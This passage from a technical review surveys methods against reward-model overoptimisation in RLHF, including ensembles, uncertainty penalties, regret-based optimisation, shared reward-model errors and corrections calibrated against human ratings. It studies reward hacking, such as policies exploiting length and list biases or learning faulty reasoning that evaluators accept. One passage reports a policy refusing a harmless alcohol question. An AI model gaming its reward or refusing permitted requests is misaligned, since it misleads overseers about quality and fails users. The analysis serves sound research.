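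Researchers have also tested ensembles that use fewer computing resources. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of low-rank adapters matched full ensembles in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of final layers alone brought only limited improvements.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, reward rules can also differ in how fast they move the policy, and slower movement can be mistaken for a better reward model. On the earlier example curve, d(1 − 0.5 log d), the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d, the square root of the KL divergence, is 2.7. After a fixed number of steps, an ordinary reward might move the policy to d = 5, where the gold reward is 0.98, while a penalised reward might move it half as far, to d = 2.5, where the gold reward is 1.35. The penalised run looks 39% better, but both runs follow the same curve, so stopping the ordinary run earlier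 would have given the same result.

Coste and colleagues partly control for this. In their main PPO comparison, they gave each method, including the single reward models, the KL penalty that produced the best final gold reward. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the variance-penalised ensemble won 63.0% of prompts against single models when labels were noisy and 60.2% when they were clean. A better choice of KL penalty therefore doesn't fully explain the ensemble's advantage. But they compared policies at the end of training, when a policy trained on a single model may already have passed its peak.

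Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance-penalised rule reduced the decline in gold reward but did not prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance, and gold reward stayed stable when training was extended to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop the decline, and its policy then ended with a much lower gold reward, so a larger KL penalty was a poor substitute for a variance penalty in this setting.

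The variance penalty also limited disagreement between ensemble members, as intended. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean moved towards responses on which the members disagreed. This may be why averaging did so little in PPO with the smallest reward models, where the mean won 50.8% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can keep increasing whatever one faulty member overrates, whereas best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses that the initial policy already writes.

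The divergences in these PPO runs can't be compared with those in best-of-n sampling. Coste and colleagues estimate the PPO divergences as half the average squared logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, which is accurate only for small changes. If the logarithm were 10 for every response, the true divergence would be 10 but the estimate would be 50.

One of their sample prompts asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated several times that it was a major hub for various airlines. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided this repetition, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south of downtown. One example proves little, but it suggests that a higher gold reward can come from removing repetition while leaving invented facts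 in place.

Sun and colleagues worked with larger models and human preference data. They trained the proxies on half of four public datasets and the judge on the other half, then plotted the judge's reward against training steps. The reward began to decline at around step 1,500 with both an ordinary reward model and the multi-headed ensemble of Yan and colleagues. An ensemble of five separate models delayed the decline slightly. With PURM, the decline began at around step 3,000, and the reward reached a higher peak.

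Slower movement could explain the delay but not the higher peak, as long as the runs would otherwise have followed the same curve. But the paper reports one run per method and no repeats, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The judge was also trained on the same mixture of datasets as the proxies, so it would probably miss any bias that the labellers in those datasets shared.

PURM fits the average reward differently from an ordinary reward model and also allows a penalty for uncertainty. When Sun and colleagues set the penalty weight to zero, the policy did only slightly better than with the ordinary reward model, so most of the gain came from the penalty. One could not have predicted PURM's lead over the five-model ensemble from test accuracy, because the ensemble was slightly more accurate in three of the four RewardBench categories.

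The reason the penalty worked is less clear. Their uncertainty measure averaged 0.031 on ordinary chat and between 0.046 and 0.065 on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text. With a weight of 10, the average penalty is only 0.34 points larger on Japanese text than on chat, while the judge's reward rose by several points during training. Over the whole PPO run, the measure rose and then fell, which they interpret as exploration followed by exploitation. But it would also fall if the policy had found responses whose inflated scores set them apart from earlier ones.

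At the end of training, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model refused harmless requests. When asked how much alcohol a person can safely drink each day, it lectured the user about responsibility, while the PURM policy discussed health guidelines. These samples come from about 2,000 steps after the ordinary model's decline began, so a developer watching for the decline would not have released that policy.

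### Better scores without a penalty

Duan and colleagues test whether a sparse Bayesian reward model produces better scores by itself, without a penalty for uncertainty. For best-of-n sampling, they used two Gemma policies of about 2 billion parameters and chose from up to 405 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5 from the original policy. They trained the proxy reward models on 40,000 comparisons, and the judge was another reward model trained on the same dataset. With the newer Gemma policy, the responses chosen by the ordinary reward model got the highest proxy scores but the lowest scores from the judge, which preferred the responses chosen by the Bayesian model.

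This pattern fits reduced overoptimisation, but the training settings may also have favoured the Bayesian model. The paper lists a learning rate for the Bayesian model that is five times that of the baselines for these reward models, and ten times for its 8-billion-parameter model. The Bayesian model passed 71.75% validation accuracy after a quarter of a pass through the data, while the baselines struggled to reach that level in one and a half passes. A higher learning rate could cause much of that difference even without the Bayesian layer. It may also help explain why the Bayesian model trained on 1,000 comparisons scored as well on RewardBench as an ordinary one trained on 20,000. The new layer may need its own learning rate, but a fair comparison would also require searching for each baseline's best rate.

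One of their tests concerns a systematic error instead of noise, using difficult pairs in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the ordinary reward model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. But accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, so the Bayesian model still scored the worse answer higher in nearly two-thirds of them.

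They then trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the policies before PPO, but the starting averages do not match the eight scores listed for each policy. Averaging those scores gives a gain of 7.5 points for the first policy (from 67.5 to 75.0) and 0.2 for the second (from 62.1 to 62.3). On the second policy, four of the five alternative methods averaged higher than the Bayesian model.

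About two-thirds of the first policy's gain came from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. PPO on 20,000 general prompts more likely changed how the policy phrased its answers than taught it that many facts. Such benchmarks also do not measure overoptimisation directly, since a policy can exploit a reward model's stylistic biases without losing any knowledge.

GPT-4.1 compared the first policy's answers before and after PPO on a set of difficult user questions. It preferred the trained policy in 50% of cases and the original in 22%. Two human experts each judged 50 pairs without knowing which policy had written which answer. They favoured the trained policy by 26 to 21 and by 25 to 10, and called the other pairs ties. These results are evidence that training helped. To show that the Bayesian reward model reduced overoptimisation, the experts would have needed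 to compare the policy trained with it to one trained with an ordinary reward model.

### Methods without a reward posterior

Wang and colleagues included ensembles in a wider benchmark, where the ensembles did worse than ordinary training. Their own method uses one reward model. They assume an adversary can change its scores for each prompt by a limited total amount, and they minimise the policy's worst-case regret. Regret here is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same changed scores. Ordinary robust optimisation instead maximises the worst-case reward.

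Suppose responses A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, and the adversary can change the scores by 2 in total. If the policy always chooses A, the adversary can lower A's score to 0, so the worst-case reward is 0. An even split between A and B has an average score of 1.5, which the adversary can lower by only 1, so the worst-case reward is 0.5. No other policy has a higher worst-case reward, so ordinary robust optimisation picks the even split despite the evidence that A is better than B.

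Minimizing worst-case regret leads to a different choice. Against a policy that always chooses A, the adversary raises B's score to 3, and the regret is 1. Against the even split, it raises A's score to 4, so the best policy earns 4, the even split earns 2.5, and the regret is 1.5. Choosing A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time minimizes the worst-case regret, at 0.75. This policy is cautious but still favors A, which the reward model ranks higher.

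Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks every response correctly, the regret method earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case method. This condition excludes the errors that do the most harm in overoptimisation. If A's true reward is 0 and B's is 1, the even split earns 0.5 and the regret method earns 0.25.

During training, their method adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy seldom produces. An uncertainty penalty would often lower the reward of rare responses instead. The full method spreads the bonus over several responses and lets the adversary make larger changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. The simpler version gives the whole bonus to a single response.

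They averaged the main results over five random seeds and took each method's highest gold reward, measured as the improvement over the initial policy:

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, full version | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO, ordinary reward | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 1.20 | 27 |
| Robust regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 29 |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 1.00 | 36 |
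| BSPO | 0.96 | 42 |
| Mean of ensemble | 0.94 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 45 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

BSPO discourages the policy from producing responses unlike the training data. InfoRM trains the reward model to discard information not needed to predict preferences. Neither estimates a distribution over rewards for use as a penalty, and neither reached the peak of ordinary PPO.

The variance penalty improved on the plain mean by 0.06, but both ensembles peaked well below ordinary GRPO. This is surprising, because averaging several reward models seldom makes the scores much worse. The ensembles may have differed from the single proxy in another way, such as the quality of their members. The penalty does not seem to have limited how far the policy moved, since the penalised ensemble peaked at a divergence between those of PPO and GRPO.

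A difference in measurement may explain part of the conflict with Coste and colleagues. They compared gold rewards after a fixed amount of optimisation, which favours methods that keep the reward from falling after its peak. Comparing peak rewards removes this advantage, because it treats every run as if the developer had stopped it at the best moment. An ensemble could have a lower peak reward and still be the safer choice for a developer who cannot tell when the peak has passed.

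Proxy quality could also affect how much an ensemble helps. The proxy behind these results agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. That is between the rates for an untuned proxy (73.6%) and a larger one (95.2%), which Wang and colleagues used for separate tests. The reward models in the 2023 trial reached only 60% to 75% accuracy in validation, so their ensembles may have had more errors to correct. But the largest reward models in that trial gained the most from ensembles, which suggests that accuracy alone does not determine the benefit.

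The other trials also included methods without a reward posterior. Sun and colleagues tested a reward model trained on additional synthetic comparisons. Like the five-model ensemble, it delayed the decline slightly, but less than PURM did. In tests by Duan and colleagues, InfoRM was among the more accurate baselines, but PPO training with it barely changed either policy's average over the eight benchmarks. This agrees with InfoRM's weak result in the table above, although in both cases the researchers were testing it as a rival to their own method.

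### Tuning and repeated runs

Most of these studies used the same judge to help choose the penalty's strength and later to measure the results. Coste and colleagues selected KL penalties by final gold reward, though they found that most reasonable variance penalties worked well. Wang and colleagues set the adversary's starting budget by comparing the proxy with the gold model on a pilot sample, and tuned the remaining settings on validation prompts that the gold model scored. A developer with only a proxy would have to collect human labels to do this.

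The developer could also use those labels to decide when to stop a run with an ordinary reward model. An uncertainty method should therefore beat such a run stopped at its best point, not only one that has collapsed. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, PURM met this standard because its peak was higher than the ordinary model's, but each was run only once. In the five-seed comparison by Wang and colleagues, neither ensemble met it.

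Repeating the policy training captures only part of the uncertainty in these results. Coste and colleagues repeated their main PPO runs three times, but with the same reward models each time. The standard deviations they report for win rates, about 3 to 4 points in PPO, show how the result varies across the five single models compared with the ensemble, but not how much it would change with a new ensemble. To estimate that, researchers would have to train several complete ensembles on new samples of comparisons.

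The methods and their baselines also differ in how much compute they use. A developer could use the compute for five reward models on one larger model instead. Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles take less compute, because a larger reward model first needs a larger pretrained network. That argument is weaker for developers who can download pretrained networks in many sizes. For them, the relevant baseline is a single reward model that uses the same total compute for training and scoring.

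## Errors that reward models share

If every reward model in an ensemble makes the same error, such as overrating a response that contains an invented reference, neither averaging their scores nor adding an uncertainty penalty will correct it. Agreement between reward models is therefore reassuring only if they seldom make the same mistakes.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among the members of an ensemble shows where the ensemble is wrong. Their reward models had 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from human comparisons of summaries. All members started from the same pretrained network, each with a new random final layer. For each member, a coin flip decided whether each comparison counted twice or not at all, so the members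 also learned from different data.

They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label, since its members should learn most from pairs on which they disagree. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 random pairs and selected the one with the most disagreement for labeling, up to 4,096 labels in total. Over five training runs, the resulting reward models were not significantly more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs. A similar method had helped in about three-quarters of the tasks in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games.

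The rule for choosing pairs might have been at fault, so Gleave and Irving also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs, with labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could calculate each ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's preference probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated.

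Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach a correlation of 1, because a score with a wide margin of error can still be right, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the ensemble members shared their errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that they did, because fine-tuning had left all the members close to the same pretrained network. They also cautioned that they had studied only summaries, where random choice may be hard to beat, and that ensembles with thousands of members might do better.

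### Ensembles with different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested that suspicion by pretraining five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They used these to compare ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without contradicting the source.

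The 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but often chose different responses. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 26% if they did not. The selecting model scored its chosen summary 2.21 higher on average than a random one, compared with 1.96 higher for models with the same pretraining and 1.68 higher for models with different pretraining. Checking a reward model only against others fine-tuned from the same network would have revealed just under half of the gap between its scores and those of models with different pretraining.

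The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the best of 64 summaries to one from the initial policy. A single reward model of the largest size reached 85.3%.

| Rule for combining scores | Different pretraining | Different fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% |

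Using reward models with different pretraining helped more than any choice of rule for combining their scores. The plain mean was the best rule overall, though with the smallest models, a more pessimistic rule that subtracted a standard deviation from the mean raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

In reinforcement learning, ensembles of reward models with different pretraining reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the average score that the larger judging model gave Reddit summaries. The score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 when the policy trained on a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 when it trained on the mean of five with different pretraining. These results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, who used labels from a gold model, but they may still be too favourable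 because the judging model had learned from the same human comparisons as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues asked a separate language model, PaLM 2, to judge the responses, they found more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse.

Training changed the policies' outputs in several ways. About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made it easier to avoid contradicting the source. Policies trained on the ensemble mean changed in much the same ways as policies trained on single members.

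Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and all five reward models in the ensemble extended that preference far beyond the lengths in the data. The lists are harder to explain, since the labels showed no preference for them. Only three of the five models produced policies that wrote lists half the time, but that was enough for the policy trained on the mean reward to write lists too. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits in the ensemble only when it used the mean, so the experiment does not show whether using the minimum reward would have prevented the lists.

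### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve when errors are correlated. They write each model's score as the response's true quality, plus a constant for the prompt, plus an error that varies between responses. The constant cannot change which response wins. Suppose each of J models has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

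Var(mean error) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five models, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the models' average error is 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68. About 1.5 independent models (1/0.68) would give the same variance. Adding more models of the same kind helps little, because the first term shrinks towards zero but the second grows towards 0.6. Even an unlimited number would reduce the variance only as much as about 1.7 independent models.

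The rest of the error variance appears as disagreement, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If the models also share the same constant for each prompt, its expected value is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

or 0.32 in the example. The two quantities always add up to σ², as the table shows for five models with a variance of 1:

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean error | Disagreement | Equivalent independent models |
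|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

If two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree less has the less reliable mean. Disagreement can still be useful within a single ensemble if shared and separate errors occur together. Both may be large on responses unlike the training data, and a penalty on disagreement would then discourage some of the shared errors too.

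Studies of language models prompted to act as judges have measured such correlations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges provided only as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. Two judges that differed only in training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Variety helps, as it did for Eisenstein and colleagues, but different models still share many errors.

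Those two studies tested judges on fixed items, but a policy in training can learn to exploit the errors its judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a policy on school mathematics problems with several language models as evaluators. Accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. The same thing happened with a single evaluator, though the reward was less smooth.

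### A theorem that favours averaging

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. They compare a policy optimised for the average of n reward models with one optimised for the gold reward, under the same KL penalty. The expected gap in gold reward between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Using four times as many models would therefore halve the bound on the gap, and using enough models would bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero.

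The proof expands the squared error of the average into n² terms, one for each pair of models, and divides their sum by n². The n terms that pair a model with itself each equal that model's squared error, and the terms that pair two different models are all zero, so the average has 1/n of a single model's squared error. The earlier bound limits the loss in gold reward to a multiple of the root-mean-square error, so this limit shrinks as 1/√n.

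The terms for different models vanish under the assumptions that the models are independent draws from some distribution, such as separate training runs, and that the mean of that distribution equals the gold reward for every response. Separate runs on the same labels may well satisfy the first assumption, because their seeds are unrelated, but the second fails. Suppose every run learns from crowdworkers who liked answers with broken web links, and each run overrates such answers by 2 points, plus or minus some error of its own. Averaging the runs removes their separate errors but leaves the shared error of 2 points.

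For unbiased independent runs, the correlation in the variance formula is zero and the formula reduces to σ²/J, so the typical error shrinks at the same 1/√n rate. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 models have a mean-error variance of 0.604 instead of 0.01. The two papers' arithmetic is therefore consistent, but their assumptions about the errors differ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. Their theorem explains why ensembles reduce errors that arise by chance in training, but it does not guarantee that they reduce errors that come from the labels or from a common pretrained network.

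### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the models' scores alone can measure the shared error. Any explanation of the scores treats each one as the response's quality plus the model's error. A second explanation can raise the supposed quality of some responses and lower that of others, by any amounts that average zero for the prompt, and change every model's error on each response by the opposite amount. The scores stay the same, so both explanations fit them equally well. The differences between the models' errors also stay the same, so the models disagree by the same amount under both explanations.

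Suppose five reward models all give a 3 to an answer that cites a made-up source. The answer may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 1 and all five models may overrate it by 2. Scoring more answers doesn't help, because the same two explanations fit each of those scores. Adding models that might share the error doesn't help either. Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration has the same form of confounding, since the data determine only the sum of the model and the discrepancy.

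To deal with shared errors, a developer can assume they have some structure, for example that they follow a few hidden factors that affect the models in different ways. Afrin and Shihab cite a method called CARE, which can recover quality from scores under such assumptions. Without such assumptions, the developer needs an anchor, a signal of quality from outside the ensemble.

### Choosing among many candidates

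The variance of the mean error also limits how far best-of-n sampling can inflate a score. Afrin and Shihab write K for the number of candidates and v for a variance that describes the mean error's tails. They assume that the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, in the sense that the average of exp(t × error) never exceeds exp(t²v/2) for any t. For any positive t, exp(t × the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all K candidates, and the average of that sum is at most K × exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2. The value of t that makes this smallest gives

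expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

plus the average of the models' constants for the prompt. The candidates do not have to be independent.

With 32 candidates and the variance of 0.68 from the example, the limit is 2.17. Five independent models would lower it to 1.18, but adding more equally correlated models, however many, would not lower it below 2.04. The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 3.07 for 1,000.

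A similar argument limits the loss in quality compared with the best candidate. The chosen response has the highest score, so any advantage in quality that another candidate has over it must be smaller than the difference between their errors. The expected loss is therefore at most twice the limit above, or 4.34 with 32 candidates. This is too loose to be informative here, because if quality is normally distributed with variance 1, the best of 32 candidates is on average only 2.07 better than one picked at random. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the actual loss never exceeded 12% of the limit.

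The assumption about tails excludes the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches in which earlier scores influence later candidates, but only if the errors still average zero and keep the same tails given everything the search has found. They warn that repeated policy training can break this condition by shifting the policy towards responses that the reward models score too highly. The bound therefore applies more to best-of-n sampling than to reinforcement learning.

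### Measuring the shared error with two anchors

An anchor usually has errors too. If a developer subtracts an anchor's rating from each model's score, the difference contains the model's error minus the anchor's error. The anchor's error is the same in every difference, so it can't be distinguished from an error that all the models share. If the anchor's error has variance τ² and is independent of the models' errors, the measured variance of the mean error is too high by τ², while disagreement among the models does not change.

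In Afrin and Shihab's correction, the developer computes the ensemble's error relative to each of two anchors and takes the covariance between the results. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, they add nothing to the covariance, so it equals the true variance of the mean error. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

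Independence is a strong requirement. Suppose both anchors are reward models that overrate invented references exactly as the ensemble does. Subtracting either anchor then removes that error, so the covariance leaves it out completely. A developer using these anchors would conclude that the shared error is small. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a reward model. An exact checker has no error, so in principle it could be used without a second anchor, but only for tasks with checkable answers.

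The same paper also turns the two-anchor estimate into a guaranteed limit on the error and tests it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of models, rules and numbers of candidates, the resulting limit was no tighter than the full range of possible scores. A useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

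### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured real ensembles, built from five reward models in three families and tested on the output of two small language models. Four reward models together were worth about 1.5 independent ones. These results are for the best of 32 responses, with another reward model as the anchor:

| Policy | Overstatement, one model | Overstatement, four models | Quality loss, one model | Quality loss, four models |
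|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360M | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen, 0.5B | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The ensemble reduced the overstatement by a third to a half, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% to 16%. A developer who judged the ensemble by the drop in overstatement would therefore overestimate how much better its choices are. The figure of 1.5 could be too low, because all the measurements used the same anchor, and the anchor's own errors were counted as errors the models share. The ensemble was also always compared with the same single model, so part of the difference could come from which models were in the ensemble.

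A second audit avoided both problems by using exact answers and testing every combination of the five models. The policy solved about 3% of the GSM8K problems per attempt, but 37% of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among 32 attempts. The mean of the five reward models picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the model that had looked best in calibration did so for 7.5%. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty and weights based on the error covariance each reached 10.8%, one problem more than the mean. Compared with the average single model, using all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Ensembles therefore helped on this task, but neither pessimistic scoring nor covariance-based weights clearly improved on plain averaging.

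Good anchors may be hardest to find where developers need them most. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

### Conservative training before optimisation

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping the policy near familiar responses from the start, as a developer might try to do if ensembles miss shared errors, can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Direct Preference Optimization at three strengths of the KL constraint (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each version further on GSM8K problems, using the mean score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models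 as the reward and exact-answer accuracy as the measure of true performance.

Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by dividing the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and adding up the positive differences over the run. Damage was 31.1 for the least conservative start, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. Average disagreement between the reward models rose much less across the same starts, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09. They suggest that conservative training narrows the range of a policy's responses, which pushes it towards responses that the reward model scores unreliably.

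The measurements give little support to this explanation. Entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's output is, was 0.81 to 0.82 for all three versions before the second stage. The most conservative policy's responses were the closest to the reward models' training data. The paper's own proof also shows that entropy rises with β, whereas the explanation requires it to fall.

The damage figures are also doubtful. The measure ignores periods when the difference between the two normalised rewards is negative, meaning that accuracy has grown more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values. The difference was negative for most of the training, and it fell as low as −3 million for the least conservative version. A value that large would arise if the starting accuracy was zero, because the formula would then divide by a tiny constant. In that case, the three damage figures are not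 on a comparable scale.

The KL penalty in the second stage also increased with β, so it may have contributed to the difference. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three values of β and one family of models, and they do not report how much results vary between repeated runs. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. Running every version several times with the same second-stage penalty would show whether a conservative start increases reward hacking.

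## Evidence from human labels and deployed systems

Finding the errors that reward models share requires evidence from outside the models. For most chatbot responses, that evidence is human judgement. People can rate only a small fraction of a policy's responses, but a few hundred ratings are enough to correct the average reward model score over thousands of them.

### Correcting an average score

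Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. The proxy scores every response, people rate a random sample of them, and the estimate adds two averages:

estimated human rating = mean proxy score + mean of (human rating − proxy score)

Suppose a reward model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, average 0.70 over 10,000 responses from one policy. People rate 400 of the responses. Their ratings are 0.08 below the scores on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62, and the differences give it a standard error of 0.30/√400 = 0.015. If the 10,000 scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, their mean has a standard error of 0.002, which adds very little uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.65. An interval based on the scores alone would be much narrower, from 0.696 to 0.704, but wrong because it ignores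 the 0.08 difference between the scores and people's ratings.

How much the scores help depends on how closely they follow the ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.40, the same 400 ratings alone give a standard error of 0.020, and reaching 0.015 would take 711. If the scores were unrelated to the ratings, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.45, and using the scores would make the estimate worse.

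In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) test a version that calibrates the proxy first. They fit a curve that predicts reference ratings from the proxy's scores and never slopes downwards. The fit can also account for response length. They then correct the predictions by adding the mean difference between the ratings and the curve. They calculate each difference with a curve fitted without that rating, because including it would make the error look too small.

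Their experiment covers five policies' answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, supplied the cheap scores, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the cost, supplied the reference ratings. Because both sets of ratings came from models, the results show how well the statistics work but not how well either model matches people. Over 50 repetitions, 95% intervals based on raw scores never contained the true average, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time, because a curve fitted to few ratings is itself uncertain. Calibration improved ranking less, raising the share of policy pairs in the right order from 91% to 94%.

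A curve fitted to one policy's responses may not suit another's, even on the same prompts. Landesberg and Narayan recommend rating 50 to 200 responses from each new policy and testing whether the mean difference between the ratings and the calibrated scores is zero. Three of their four new policies passed. The fourth had instructions to give confusing, unhelpful answers, and the calibrated scores overstated its quality by 0.31, nearly a third of the scale. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065. The test checks only the average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking ten score bands separately.

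### Why the corrected score is not safe to optimise

The corrected average is a valid estimate for one fixed policy. The correction does not make the reward model a better optimisation target, because subtracting 0.08 from every score leaves best-of-n choices and the KL-penalised optimum unchanged.

The mean difference also doesn't show which responses the reward model overrates. The model in the example might overrate every response by about 0.08, or it might overrate one response in ten by 0.80 and be right on average about the rest. If the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, the second case also gives a mean difference of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the overrated responses in that case have the highest scores, best-of-16 sampling will pick one of them 81% of the time, and the mean difference for the selected responses will fall to about −0.65 or lower.

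Ratings of the old policy's responses would not show this fall, but 400 ratings of the selected responses would, so each new policy needs its own sample. Developers who rate many checkpoints and keep the highest-rated one also face the optimiser's curse. With 30 equally good checkpoints and independent standard errors of 0.015, the highest estimate will be about 0.03 too high on average. Rating a fresh sample from the chosen checkpoint removes this bias.

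Bridge also uses a small set of human labels. It can change rankings because it estimates how the gap varies with features such as length. Unlike Bridge, prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about the form of the gap, but it corrects only the average.

### Choosing the best of four responses

Developers often check a proxy by correlating its scores with reference ratings across many prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examines whether this correlation shows how well a judge selects responses. The benchmark has 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four comparable responses each, and GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100.

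The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three-quarters of the variation in the judge's scores, and four-fifths of the variation in the reference ratings, was between prompts. The judge's scores could therefore match the reference ratings on which prompts tend to get good answers without identifying the best answer to a given prompt. Best-of-n sampling uses only the comparison between answers to the same prompt.

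Landesberg measures the benefit of selection by recovery, which is the judge's improvement over a random choice as a share of the largest possible improvement. If random responses average 0.70 in quality and the best of four averages 0.80, a recovery of 21% means that the judge's choices average 0.721. In the benchmark, recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

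In a simple case, recovery equals the correlation within a prompt. Suppose quality and scores both have standard normal distributions, with correlation ρ. A response that scores s then has an expected quality of ρs. The highest of four scores averages 1.03, so the chosen response has an average quality of 1.03ρ, while the best of the four has an average quality of 1.03. Recovery is the ratio of the two, which is ρ. A developer who used the overall correlation of 0.47 as ρ would expect more than twice the recovery that the judge achieved.

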